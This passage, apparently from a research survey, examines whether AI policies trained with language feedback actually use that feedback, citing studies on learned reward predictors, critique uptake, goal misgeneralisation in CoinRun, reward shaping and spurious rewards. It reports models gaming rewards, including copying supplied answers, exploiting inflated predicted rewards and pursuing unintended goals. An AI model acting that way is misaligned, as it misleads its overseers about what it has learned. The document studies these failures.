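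In one version, the predictor kept the same 100 records throughout. By step 96, it was overestimating the value of the policy's proposals by about 2.0, on a scale where the rewards for predicted gains ran from −6 to 6. In the other version, the researchers paused three times to run the proposals the predictor rated highest, and added the measured results to its records. The overestimate stayed below 1: it was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 by step 128, after a fourth round of real tests.

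A constant overestimate would do little harm, because GRPO and similar algorithms compare proposals only with others in the same group. Ranking errors were a more serious problem. Early in training, the predictor with fixed records ranked two proposals correctly 72% of the time. By step 128, this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, so on average the reward was pushing the policy in the wrong direction. With updated records, the figure stayed between 61% and 69%.

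For example, the predictor with fixed records estimated that a certain optimiser change would improve one family of models by 0.7 to 1.25, but the measured result was −1.46. The policy received only the prediction, so the share of its proposals for that family containing the change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other version, the first round of real tests included the change, its bad result was added to the records, and the share fell to 8%.

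Which proposals the researchers tested also mattered. When they ran randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the policy's average gain on new tasks dropped from 17.1 to 10.8 (in thousandths of a bit per byte of text). Training is about to reinforce the highest-rated proposals, so overestimating those does the most damage. Fresh human ratings of a policy's highest-scoring answers might catch similar overestimates by an ordinary reward model, but this experiment didn't test that.

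### What people can still know about the reward

Knowing a reward's inputs can help people find problems. In that experiment, an engineer could read all 100 records, notice that none covered the optimiser change, and suspect that the prediction was a guess. A reader can also find mistakes and gaps in comparisons and rubrics. But nobody could have worked out from the records that the predicted gain would be 0.7 or more. If "interpretable" means only that engineers know what they gave the model, it doesn't establish premise 2, which depends on what the model rewards.

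People can also find regularities in the scores. Nobody has read the rule GPT-4o uses to judge answers, but the label swaps showed that, in those tests, it favoured the more recent date. This finding came from an experiment, not from the judge's explanations, and it helps predict what a policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would be rewarded for. Features and recovered principles can suggest which regularities to test, but each test covers one property at a time, and a policy in training will try combinations that nobody thought of.

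In the most demanding sense, people can read a reward model if they can predict how it will score new responses. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* came close to this, but they inferred each verdict from an explanation of that same verdict. A proper test would ask people which of two new responses the model will score higher. If the model's critiques describe what it rewards, people who have read its critiques of earlier responses should do better than people who have seen only the responses and scores. The advantage should be greatest on pairs where the stated reason and the usual shortcuts, such as length, favor different responses.

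Someone could predict the score perfectly and still misjudge the proposals' real value. By step 128, a person who could anticipate every output of the predictor with fixed records, and who ranked the proposals accordingly, would have ranked their real value wrongly 63% of the time. That person would still have understood what training was rewarding, and premise 2 requires only that.

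## Whether the agent takes up what the feedback says

Suppose a trainer tells the warehouse robot "the left aisle is wet" and trains it on the comment, and the next day the robot avoids the left aisle. The comment may have played no part, because the robot also lost a point for every wet tile. Premise 3 of the argument from readable feedback requires uptake, the degree to which an agent's behaviour depends on the content of the feedback and not merely on its presence.

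Language models often receive feedback partway through a task. The model answers a question, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again with the critique in its prompt. The usual training objective is the expected total reward over both attempts:

J = E[r₀ + r₁]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first answer and r₁ is the reward for the revision. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this objective would still be well defined if every critique were replaced with meaningless tokens. A policy can therefore raise its reward while learning to ignore the critiques. It will use them only if that is an easier way to produce a good revision than starting again.

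Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, trained a model on maths problems with solutions to other problems in its prompt, and found that the model often ignored them. Such examples had raised accuracy when the researchers supplied them at test time, but in training they gave no advantage over ordinary GRPO. Answering directly earned the same reward and was usually simpler. In one case the model had to find an area in a triangle with reflected points, and the example dealt with a triangle and parallel lines. The model noted the difference, called the example "not directly applicable" and made a new plan, although the example's method would have worked.

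Criticism of the model's own work would be harder to dismiss as irrelevant than those examples. But when Li and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to the same problem, it went wrong in a different way. It used the answer only by copying it, so its accuracy rose sharply in training but on new problems was no better than with GRPO.

The researchers then kept only examples from closely related problems, condensed them into notes on general principles, and told the model to assess the notes before planning. Across four maths tests, the resulting model averaged 44.7% without notes and 47.4% with them. Nearly all of the improvement came from one test, where accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. On the other three, it changed by less than two points. A model trained with ordinary GRPO got worse when it received notes, falling from 42.8% to 39.6%. The researchers' model also earned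 a small bonus for writing under set headings, so a written assessment of the notes does not by itself show that the model used them.

### Learning to do without the critique

Most people want a model's first answer to be good without a round of criticism. Song and colleagues therefore looked for ways to use critiques to improve a model's first attempt. Their learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the critiques.

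In their first method, self-distillation, the model revises its answer with the critique in its context. Training then makes the revision more probable given the original question alone. The advantage of a revision is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed and every revision does, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the revisions only with each other would make all their advantages zero, as happens in GRPO when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

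The other method trains the model to predict the critique from the question and its own answer. It adds this loss to the usual objective:

loss = −log p(critique | question, answer)

The model can learn from every word of the critique, even when its answer receives no reward. This helps most on puzzles such as Binary Matrix, which the untrained model solved only 0.1% of the time.

A model could learn to predict a critique such as "you forgot that B might be lying" and still make the same mistake. Song and colleagues argue, for a simplified mathematical setting, that learning to predict critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. In their experiments, learning to predict critiques also improved the model's answers. The figures below are the percentages of first answers that were correct, with no critique available at test time.

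| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, critique and revision | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Ordinary training with critiques in the prompt did not improve first answers on three of the four tasks, but it improved them a great deal on the fourth, Binary Matrix. The gains from the new methods were much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition problems, than on the puzzles.

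To find out whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that told the learner only whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tasks they tried, Knights and Knaves and MATH500. So the critiques contained something useful beyond the verdict, though it may not have been the criticism. The critic was almost 30 times the learner's size and could easily have included part of the solution. One way to check would be to give the learner a critique of a different wrong answer to the same puzzle. Any hints about the solution would still apply, but the description of the error would no longer fit.

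Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without asking for a revision. The model answers, receives feedback such as an error message, and then scores the answer it has already written, token by token, with the feedback in its prompt. The advantage of each token is

log [ p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

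In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.09 afterwards, the plus sign's advantage is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. A token whose probability hasn't changed gets an advantage of zero.

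The advantage in this method measures how much the feedback affected the model. If the model ignored the feedback, every advantage would be zero and it would learn nothing, whereas the objective J can still reward a model that ignores its critiques. But a nonzero advantage doesn't show that the model used what the feedback says, because an irrelevant error message might also shift the probabilities. Recomputing the advantages with an error message from a different program would show how much of the shift depends on the message's content.

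On a set of 131 programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The feedback could include both error messages and a correct solution that the model had found in another attempt. In slightly shorter runs, the trained model reached 39.9% with only the program's output as feedback, 42.6% with only such solutions, and 48.3% with both. Someone who read only the error messages would have missed much of what the model was learning from. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO for one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

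### A robot that reacted to the presence of words

An agent can respond strongly to feedback without using any of its content. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Fast-WAM, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. They added a fixed error, or drift, to every motion command, so the hand kept sliding off course. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the drift by comparing the commanded movements with the actual ones, and a template turned the estimate into text such as "Push back moderately to the robot's right and slightly upward."

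With a random drift in each episode, the policy completed 42% of its tasks without feedback, but only 16% when the researchers appended the feedback to its instruction. The feedback itself was good, since a simple program raised success to 93% by subtracting the estimated drift from the robot's commands, but the policy did not use it correctly. When the researchers described a drift and then the opposite drift, the policy changed its planned movement in the same way both times, so the words "push right" in the log did not predict that the robot would push right. When there was no drift, adding a 38-word note with no content cut success from 96% to 51%.

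Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy by imitation, not reinforcement learning, to use the feedback. The policy was given target movements to copy, each of which was its own plan with the estimated drift subtracted. At first, the policy could learn the right movement for each recorded situation without using the text, because each situation came with only one piece of feedback.

They used counterfactual feedback so that a policy could not succeed by ignoring the text. Half the time, they replaced the feedback with a description of a different drift and changed the target to match. Suppose the policy plans to move the hand 0.20 units to the right. If the text describes a leftward drift of 0.10, the target is 0.30, and if it describes a rightward drift of 0.10, the target is 0.10. The camera image is identical in both cases, so a policy that ignores the text can do no better than output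 0.20, which is off by 0.10 every time.

The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time. Fast-WAM has one module that predicts how the scene will unfold and another that turns the prediction into movement. The results depended on which module received the feedback.

| Training | Success, constant drift | Success, random drift |
|---|---|---|
| No training, feedback in the instruction | 0% | 16% |
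| Imitation without the feedback text | 0% | 22% |
| Imitation, both modules read the feedback | 2% | 42% |
| Imitation, only the action module reads it | 22% | 53% |
| The same, with markers separating feedback from instruction | 47% | 56% |
| The same, with counterfactual feedback | 82% | 80% |

With eight times as many training episodes, the full method reached 87% and 84%. Each figure comes from 45 test episodes, so differences of a few points mean little, but the increase from 56% to 80% amounts to 11 episodes. Counterfactual feedback made the largest single difference under both kinds of drift.

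Success rates alone don't show that the policy follows the text, so the researchers also measured how its planned movement changed when they added feedback. They took the cosine of the angle between the direction of this change and the direction the feedback called for, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Basic imitation scored 0.58 and the full method scored 0.95. Reversing the feedback also reversed the movement. These results are direct evidence that the policy uses the feedback. The wording in the tests differed from the wording in training, so the policy had not simply memorised phrases.

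It still depended on the choice of words. In experiments with a two-armed robot, the cosine was 0.88 when the feedback named joints by function, such as "elbow", but 0.36 when it numbered them, such as "left joint 3". The trained policy also followed mistaken feedback. When there was no drift, its success rate fell from 96% to 89% because Claude sometimes reported one.

The experiment shows that a policy can learn to act on the content of feedback, at least when the feedback comes from a template and describes a few directions and sizes. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce the same result, since J doesn't specifically reward a policy for acting on that content. An engineer could add this incentive by designing tasks in which the rewarded action depends on the feedback and on nothing else the agent can see.

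### What a test of uptake has to compare

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the warehouse robot takes up the comment "the left aisle is wet". The obvious approach is to compare its behaviour with and without the comment. As Fast-WAM's reaction to the empty note shows, that comparison mixes the effect of the content with the effect of having any text at all. A sound test needs several conditions:

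| What the robot receives | Share of runs in which it turns right |
|---|---|
| No text | 50% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 60% |
| A comment from a different run | 65% |
| "The left aisle is wet" | 90% |
| "The left aisle is dry" | 15% |

With these invented figures, the comment appears to raise the share of right turns by 40 percentage points. But 10 of those points would come from any text of that length, and another 5 from any comment that sounds like a trainer's. That leaves 25 points that depend on this particular comment:

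90 − 50 = (60 − 50) + (65 − 60) + (90 − 65)

Comparing feedback with no text can also understate how much a policy uses the feedback. If extra text disrupts a policy, as it did Fast-WAM, the policy may do no better with feedback than with no text, even if it makes good use of the content. Comparing feedback with filler would reveal that use.

Shuffling comments between runs keeps their style, length and vocabulary but breaks their link to what happened. The tester has to check the shuffled comments, since a comment from another run may also be true of this one. Contradictory text tests whether the robot understands if a comment is favorable or unfavorable. A robot that has learned only that comments about the left aisle mean trouble there would turn right whether the comment said "wet" or "dry".

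In the contradictory condition, the tester should record what the robot does as well as whether it succeeds. If the aisle is wet and the robot acts on the false comment, it will do badly, which is evidence that it took up the comment. A robot that ignores the comment because its camera shows a puddle has read the comment and rightly rejected it. The test is therefore clearest when the robot cannot check the comment for itself, such as when the aisle is around a corner.

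Agents may also fail to act on correct feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found some evidence of this in a model they tested before training. When the prompt contained the feedback and, where one was available, a correct solution, the model's new attempt produced the same program output as its failed attempt 10% of the time. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt raised this share to 30%. Seeing the failed attempt apparently made the model more likely to repeat it, even though the feedback described the fault. A person who had read only the feedback would have expected a different program.

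These comparisons take little compute when the feedback is in the agent's prompt. If the agent learned from the feedback during training, the tester has to train several agents for each condition, because two runs with identical feedback can still produce different policies.

### Feedback that is available only in training

An older experiment shows why these controls matter for agents that have learned from feedback and then act without it. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "put a yellow ball next to the green box". The agent learned from recorded runs of a policy that moved at random, and a program commented on each step of these runs. Walking into a wall produced the comment "Not a good idea! You can't move forward while you're facing the wall." Completing part of the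 task produced praise that named what had been done. At all other steps, the comment was "No feedback available."

The researchers tested the agent on new layouts and on combinations it had never seen, such as a yellow box after training with yellow keys and green boxes. Training with feedback often improved its results, even when the researchers replaced all comments at test time with a constant, meaningless input. In most cases, real comments at test time helped only if the agent was otherwise doing badly. By then, most of what the agent had gained from the feedback was in its weights.

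However, the agent may have gained this from the timing of the feedback rather than its wording. The environment gave no reward until the whole task was complete, so any comment other than "No feedback available." was an earlier sign that something noteworthy had just happened, and praise was a sign of progress. An agent could learn from when praise appeared without using the part that mentioned a yellow ball. The researchers could have tested this by replacing every piece of praise with the same string of nonsense, which would have kept the timing and removed the content. If an agent trained on the nonsense had done equally well, that would have shown that a simple signal was enough.

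### Checking an interpretation before acting on it

In all of these experiments, researchers had to infer from behaviour how the agent had interpreted its feedback. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure called TRACE, in which the agent writes down its interpretation. TRACE searches for an acceptable answer and does not train a policy, but it makes the agent's uptake of feedback unusually easy to inspect.

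Suppose a user rejects a film recommendation with "I wanted something from the 90s". TRACE extracts a tentative constraint, that the film must be from the 1990s. It then recommends several films that satisfy the constraint and checks whether the user's replies contradict it. If the user complains that a film is too old, TRACE drops the constraint. If the user complains that it isn't a comedy, TRACE keeps the constraint and has a new one to test. Only constraints that pass a set number of tests are added to the list that all later recommendations must satisfy.

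If a wrong constraint has a probability q of drawing a contradictory reply in each test, it survives m independent tests with probability

(1 − q)^m

With q = 0.5 and five tests, that is about 3%. More tests catch more mistakes but use up more of the user's patience. When limited to showing the user 20 sets of recommendations, the procedure ended with an acceptable one 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for methods that only put the feedback in a language model's prompt.

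The researchers also randomly replaced extracted constraints with wrong ones. TRACE's success rate fell from 90% with no replacements to 60% with half the constraints wrong, while the rate for the best method that accepted every constraint immediately fell from 23% to 8%. TRACE's resistance to wrong constraints depends on recognising contradictions correctly. In a version that used feedback only to reject constraints, the share of runs that found an acceptable recommendation fell from 57% to 21% when a language model, rather than a set of fixed rules, identified the contradictions. TRACE is also limited to requirements that somebody has anticipated, because it needs a list of possible constraints.

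A person can read the list of accepted constraints at any point to see how TRACE has interpreted the feedback. But a correct list doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. In a travel-planning test with 50 requests, TRACE accepted all of the user's stated requirements 84% of the time with a small language model and 86% of the time with a much stronger one. The stronger model's plans passed every check 90% of the time, compared with 16% for the small model's plans.

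## Why the same feedback can produce different policies

An agent may learn everything in its trainer's comments and still act unexpectedly in a new situation. This is incompatible with premise 4 of the argument from readable feedback, which requires that what the policy learned from the comments determines how the agent acts in other situations.

Suppose the warehouse has a north aisle and a south aisle, and both lead to the delivery point. A leaking pipe keeps two tiles in the north aisle wet, which makes them shiny. The south aisle is dry and dull. After some training the robot always goes south, earns +1 for each delivery, and hears "good, you kept off the wet floor".

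A robot could be following any of three rules here: avoid wet tiles, avoid the north aisle, or avoid shiny tiles. All three lead to the same actions in the same states, so they earn the same return and the same praise. They come apart only when somebody changes the building:

| Situation | Avoids wet tiles | Avoids the north aisle | Avoids shiny tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: north wet and shiny, south dry and dull | South, +1 | South, +1 | South, +1 |
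| The leak moves: south wet and shiny, north dry and dull | North, +1 | South, −1 | North, +1 |
| No leak: both dry, south polished | Either, +1 | South, +1 | North, +1 |
| Water on a dull mat in the north, south dry and polished | South, +1 | South, +1 | North, −1 |

Moving the leak exposes the robot that avoids the north aisle, but not the one that avoids shiny tiles. When both aisles are dry, the robots take different routes but all score +1, so a tester who records only scores cannot tell them apart.

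The rule an agent learns in training depends on other things besides the feedback, such as which feature its network learns most easily.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in trained agents. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. For example, a robot that drives smoothly down the flooded south aisle shows goal misgeneralisation, while one that crashes into the shelves has lost its competence.

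Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

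Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent running past the coin often hits it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, so the 59% is weak evidence that the trained agent had partly learned to seek the coin. The small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

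"Run to the end" is ambiguous because the agent could have been heading right or heading for the wall. To test which it was, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the second network that predicts returns during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two networks were trained together on the same rewards but learned different things, and neither learned to value the coin.

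In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mainly learned the colour. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually influenced their maze agents more than colour did. Someone who knew only that an agent earned points for reaching a yellow line could not have predicted either result.

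Brown and Young also show that an agent's earlier training affects its later preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

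Brown and Young gave every object a score to represent each agent's preferences. In about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its whole training history. This suggests people might eventually be able to predict how an agent will generalise, but they would need to know about its network and earlier training as well as its latest feedback.

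More varied training can remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location. An engineer also has to know in advance which features to separate.

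### The same examples in different language models

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar ambiguity for language models. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and their motive could be either to pick the cheapest crew or to follow a charter whose rules never mention cost. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice.

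Although the models had learned from identical examples, those that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the motives conflicted, while those that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. The charter model went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, and the profit model went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%. Yet in ordinary conversation, the charter model endorsed the charter about as often as before. These results come from one invented task, mostly with a single training run per condition, and the models were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

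The starting model and the surrounding text also affect what a model learns. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) trained copies of a model, saved at different points in its initial training, on the same insecure code. Some copies then gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) kept the training examples the same and changed only the fixed text before each user's question. That text greatly affected how far the new behaviour, such as constantly mentioning goblins, spread to other contexts.

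### Different rewards with the same best policy

The reverse can also happen, because rewards that look very different may have the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied engineers' habit of adding small rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. They identified a type of addition that never changes which policies are optimal. An engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

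F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and the same happens all the way along. Only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is set to zero when a run ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, the other term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so the total is the same. The robot can't choose where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking doesn't change.

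Suppose the robot starts 10 tiles from the delivery point and γ is 1. One engineer adds 0.1 to the reward for each tile the robot moves towards the delivery point and subtracts 0.1 for each tile it moves away. Another engineer reverses the signs. Both adjust the final reward so that the potential ends at zero.

| Run | Original reward | Bonus for approaching | Bonus for moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
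| Delivers by the dry route | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stays at the dock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Delivers over two wet tiles | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The order is the same in every column. Even with the bonus for moving away, the robot's best policy is still to deliver by the dry route, though someone who read the code would probably expect it to move away from the delivery point. A robot that circles back to the same tile gains nothing from a potential, whereas it would collect the earlier reward of 0.02 on every move.

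The final settlement is easy to overlook. Suppose the engineer omits it and rewards the robot 0.2 per tile for approaching. Staying at the dock then earns 0, while delivering over two wet tiles earns −1 + 2 = 1. If every route is wet, the robot should now deliver, although under the original reward it should have stayed at the dock.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that preserves the best policy in every environment. But the trained policy can still change even when the best policy doesn't. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for certain learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. A robot rewarded for moving away learns as if it had started with the mistaken estimate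 that distant tiles are valuable. If training stops too early, some of that mistake may remain.

Nobody could tell from the robot's perfect dry deliveries which of the three rewards in the table it had been trained on. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies the same. It also discusses evidence that watching an agent on several tasks narrows down the possible rewards.

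This ambiguity matters less for predicting behaviour than the one about the wet aisle. Rewards that differ only by a potential make the same behaviour optimal everywhere, so choosing the wrong one doesn't affect predictions about a fully trained agent. But "avoid wet tiles" and "avoid the north aisle" lead to different behaviour once the leak moves.

### Random rewards that improved mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported a result that seemed to break the connection between reward and policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500.

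| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards rarely helped models from other families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward carried real information about the answer.

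Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already writing before the training. Its answers contained code 65% of the time, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to over 90%. When the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

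Random rewards favour code no more than anything else, so Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in GRPO itself. They suspected the cap on how far one update can move a probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a cap of 20%. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%, the cap blocks further movement in that direction but allows movement back. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the cap can only block its decreases. A token that starts at 0.5 can hit either limit. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

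Wu and colleagues confirmed the gains on MATH-500 but suspected that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

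They also found that the standard chat format made the original model look worse than it was, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. In the current version of their paper, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements".

But memorisation is probably not the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They trained two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully selected data. Both copies learned from exactly the same answers and random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs for each set of answers.

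With answers written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later copy's by 4.5. With answers written by the later copy, the average gains were 2.9 points for the earlier copy and 13.7 for the later one. The best single run took the later copy from 13.5% to 80%, but most runs gained far less. Since both copies received the same answers and rewards in each comparison, the difference between their gains must have come from the models.

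In another experiment, every question consisted of random tokens. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The wording of the prompt affected what the model learned even when the reward contained no information.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, concludes that the cause of the gains is still unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and caps. Whichever explanation is right, someone who knew that the reward was a coin toss would have predicted no improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The improvement alone might have led someone to guess that the reward was for correct answers.

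### Whether naming the feature helps

Feedback in language can reduce this ambiguity by naming the feature that matters. If the robot learns from the word "wet" in its trainer's praise, it should have fewer rules to choose from.

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) provides direct evidence that agents trained with the same rewards can learn different policies. Agents earned a reward for choosing the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so agents could identify it by any of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Others also had to predict an explanation that mentioned only one feature, and they chose by that feature more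 than 85% of the time. The explanations did not change which choices earned a reward. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found the same effect in agents that learned from an expert's recorded choices instead of their own.

The effect of language feedback depends on whether the agent can connect the words to the right features. Suppose a robot learns to predict the comment "you kept off the wet floor", and in training every wet tile is shiny and in the north aisle. It could predict the comment perfectly by checking whether it had gone south. A robot built on a language model has an advantage because it may have already learned from other text and images that wet things are not always shiny and can be anywhere. A robot that starts from nothing would need training examples that use "wet" in situations where water, shine and location vary separately.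 In those situations, an ordinary reward could also distinguish avoiding water from avoiding shine or going south.

The documents in Baines and colleagues' experiment were also a form of language, and they determined which motive the models adopted when the examples left it open. But they had less influence on rules the examples never demonstrated. In one test, the documents described all seven clauses of the charter, while the examples illustrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to only 53%. They also mattered less when the researchers used GRPO instead of imitation. In a version without written reasoning, they increased charter-following by only 8%, compared with 34% under imitation, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

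A proper test in the warehouse would train many robots on the same runs with the same scores and vary only the comment. One group would receive "good, you kept off the wet floor", another "good, you kept out of the north aisle", and a third "good, you kept off the shiny tiles", while a control group would receive only "good". The tester would then run every robot through the altered buildings in the table, without comments, and record the routes as well as the scores.

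Suppose 17 of the 20 robots that were told about the wet floor avoid water, compared with 8 of the 20 in the control group. This could be because any longer comment helps robots notice water. But if most of the robots that were told about the north aisle avoid it even when it is dry, and most of those that were told about shiny tiles avoid polished floors, then the content of the comments must have determined which rule the robots learned. Unlike counterfactual feedback, which showed whether a policy follows the comments it is currently given, this test would show whether comments from training still affect the policy's behavior after they are removed.

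The tester should also repeat the training with a few runs in which the reward contradicts the comment, such as taking away a point for a delivery through a dry north aisle. In the charter model, contradictory examples undid most of the documents' influence when they made up just two per cent of the total. If a similar share of contradictory runs makes the robots abandon the rule their trainer named, then a reader could safely infer the policy from the comments only after checking the rewards too.

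## Explanations of a policy written by another model

When the feedback and rewards used to train a policy do not show what it learned, a second model can watch the agent and explain its behaviour, even if the agent is a warehouse robot that cannot produce language. This method relies on premise 5, that the explanation states what produced the action. But the second model usually sees only situations and actions, so it has to guess the reasons, and the easiest guess is the reason a person would have had.

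### Reasons borrowed from human players

One early method deliberately produced guesses about an agent's reasons. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Rationalization*, recorded people thinking aloud while they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. They then trained a translation network to turn a game situation and a move into the kind of sentence a player would have said. When a separate agent played the game, the network supplied reasons for the agent's moves.

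Suppose the agent has learned to move left whenever a certain log is on the screen, and a human player in the same position would move left to avoid a truck. The network will probably produce a sentence about the truck, because its training compared its sentences only with human sentences, never with the calculation that chose the agent's move. The method is therefore designed to produce plausible explanations. Ehsan and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with these explanations than with the alternatives tested, which is a fair measure of plausibility but doesn't show why the agent moved.

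### Describing a path through a decision tree

A language model has less room to invent reasons if it has to describe something extracted from the agent. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a decision tree for this. They first copy the agent's policy into the tree, much as VIPER does, and need to do so only once per agent.

To explain an action, the method follows the tree from its first question to the ending that applies. For the warehouse robot, the path might be "carrying a box: yes; left aisle wet: yes; turn right". A template turns this path into text. A language model then receives the text, a description of the environment and a few worked examples, and writes the explanation.

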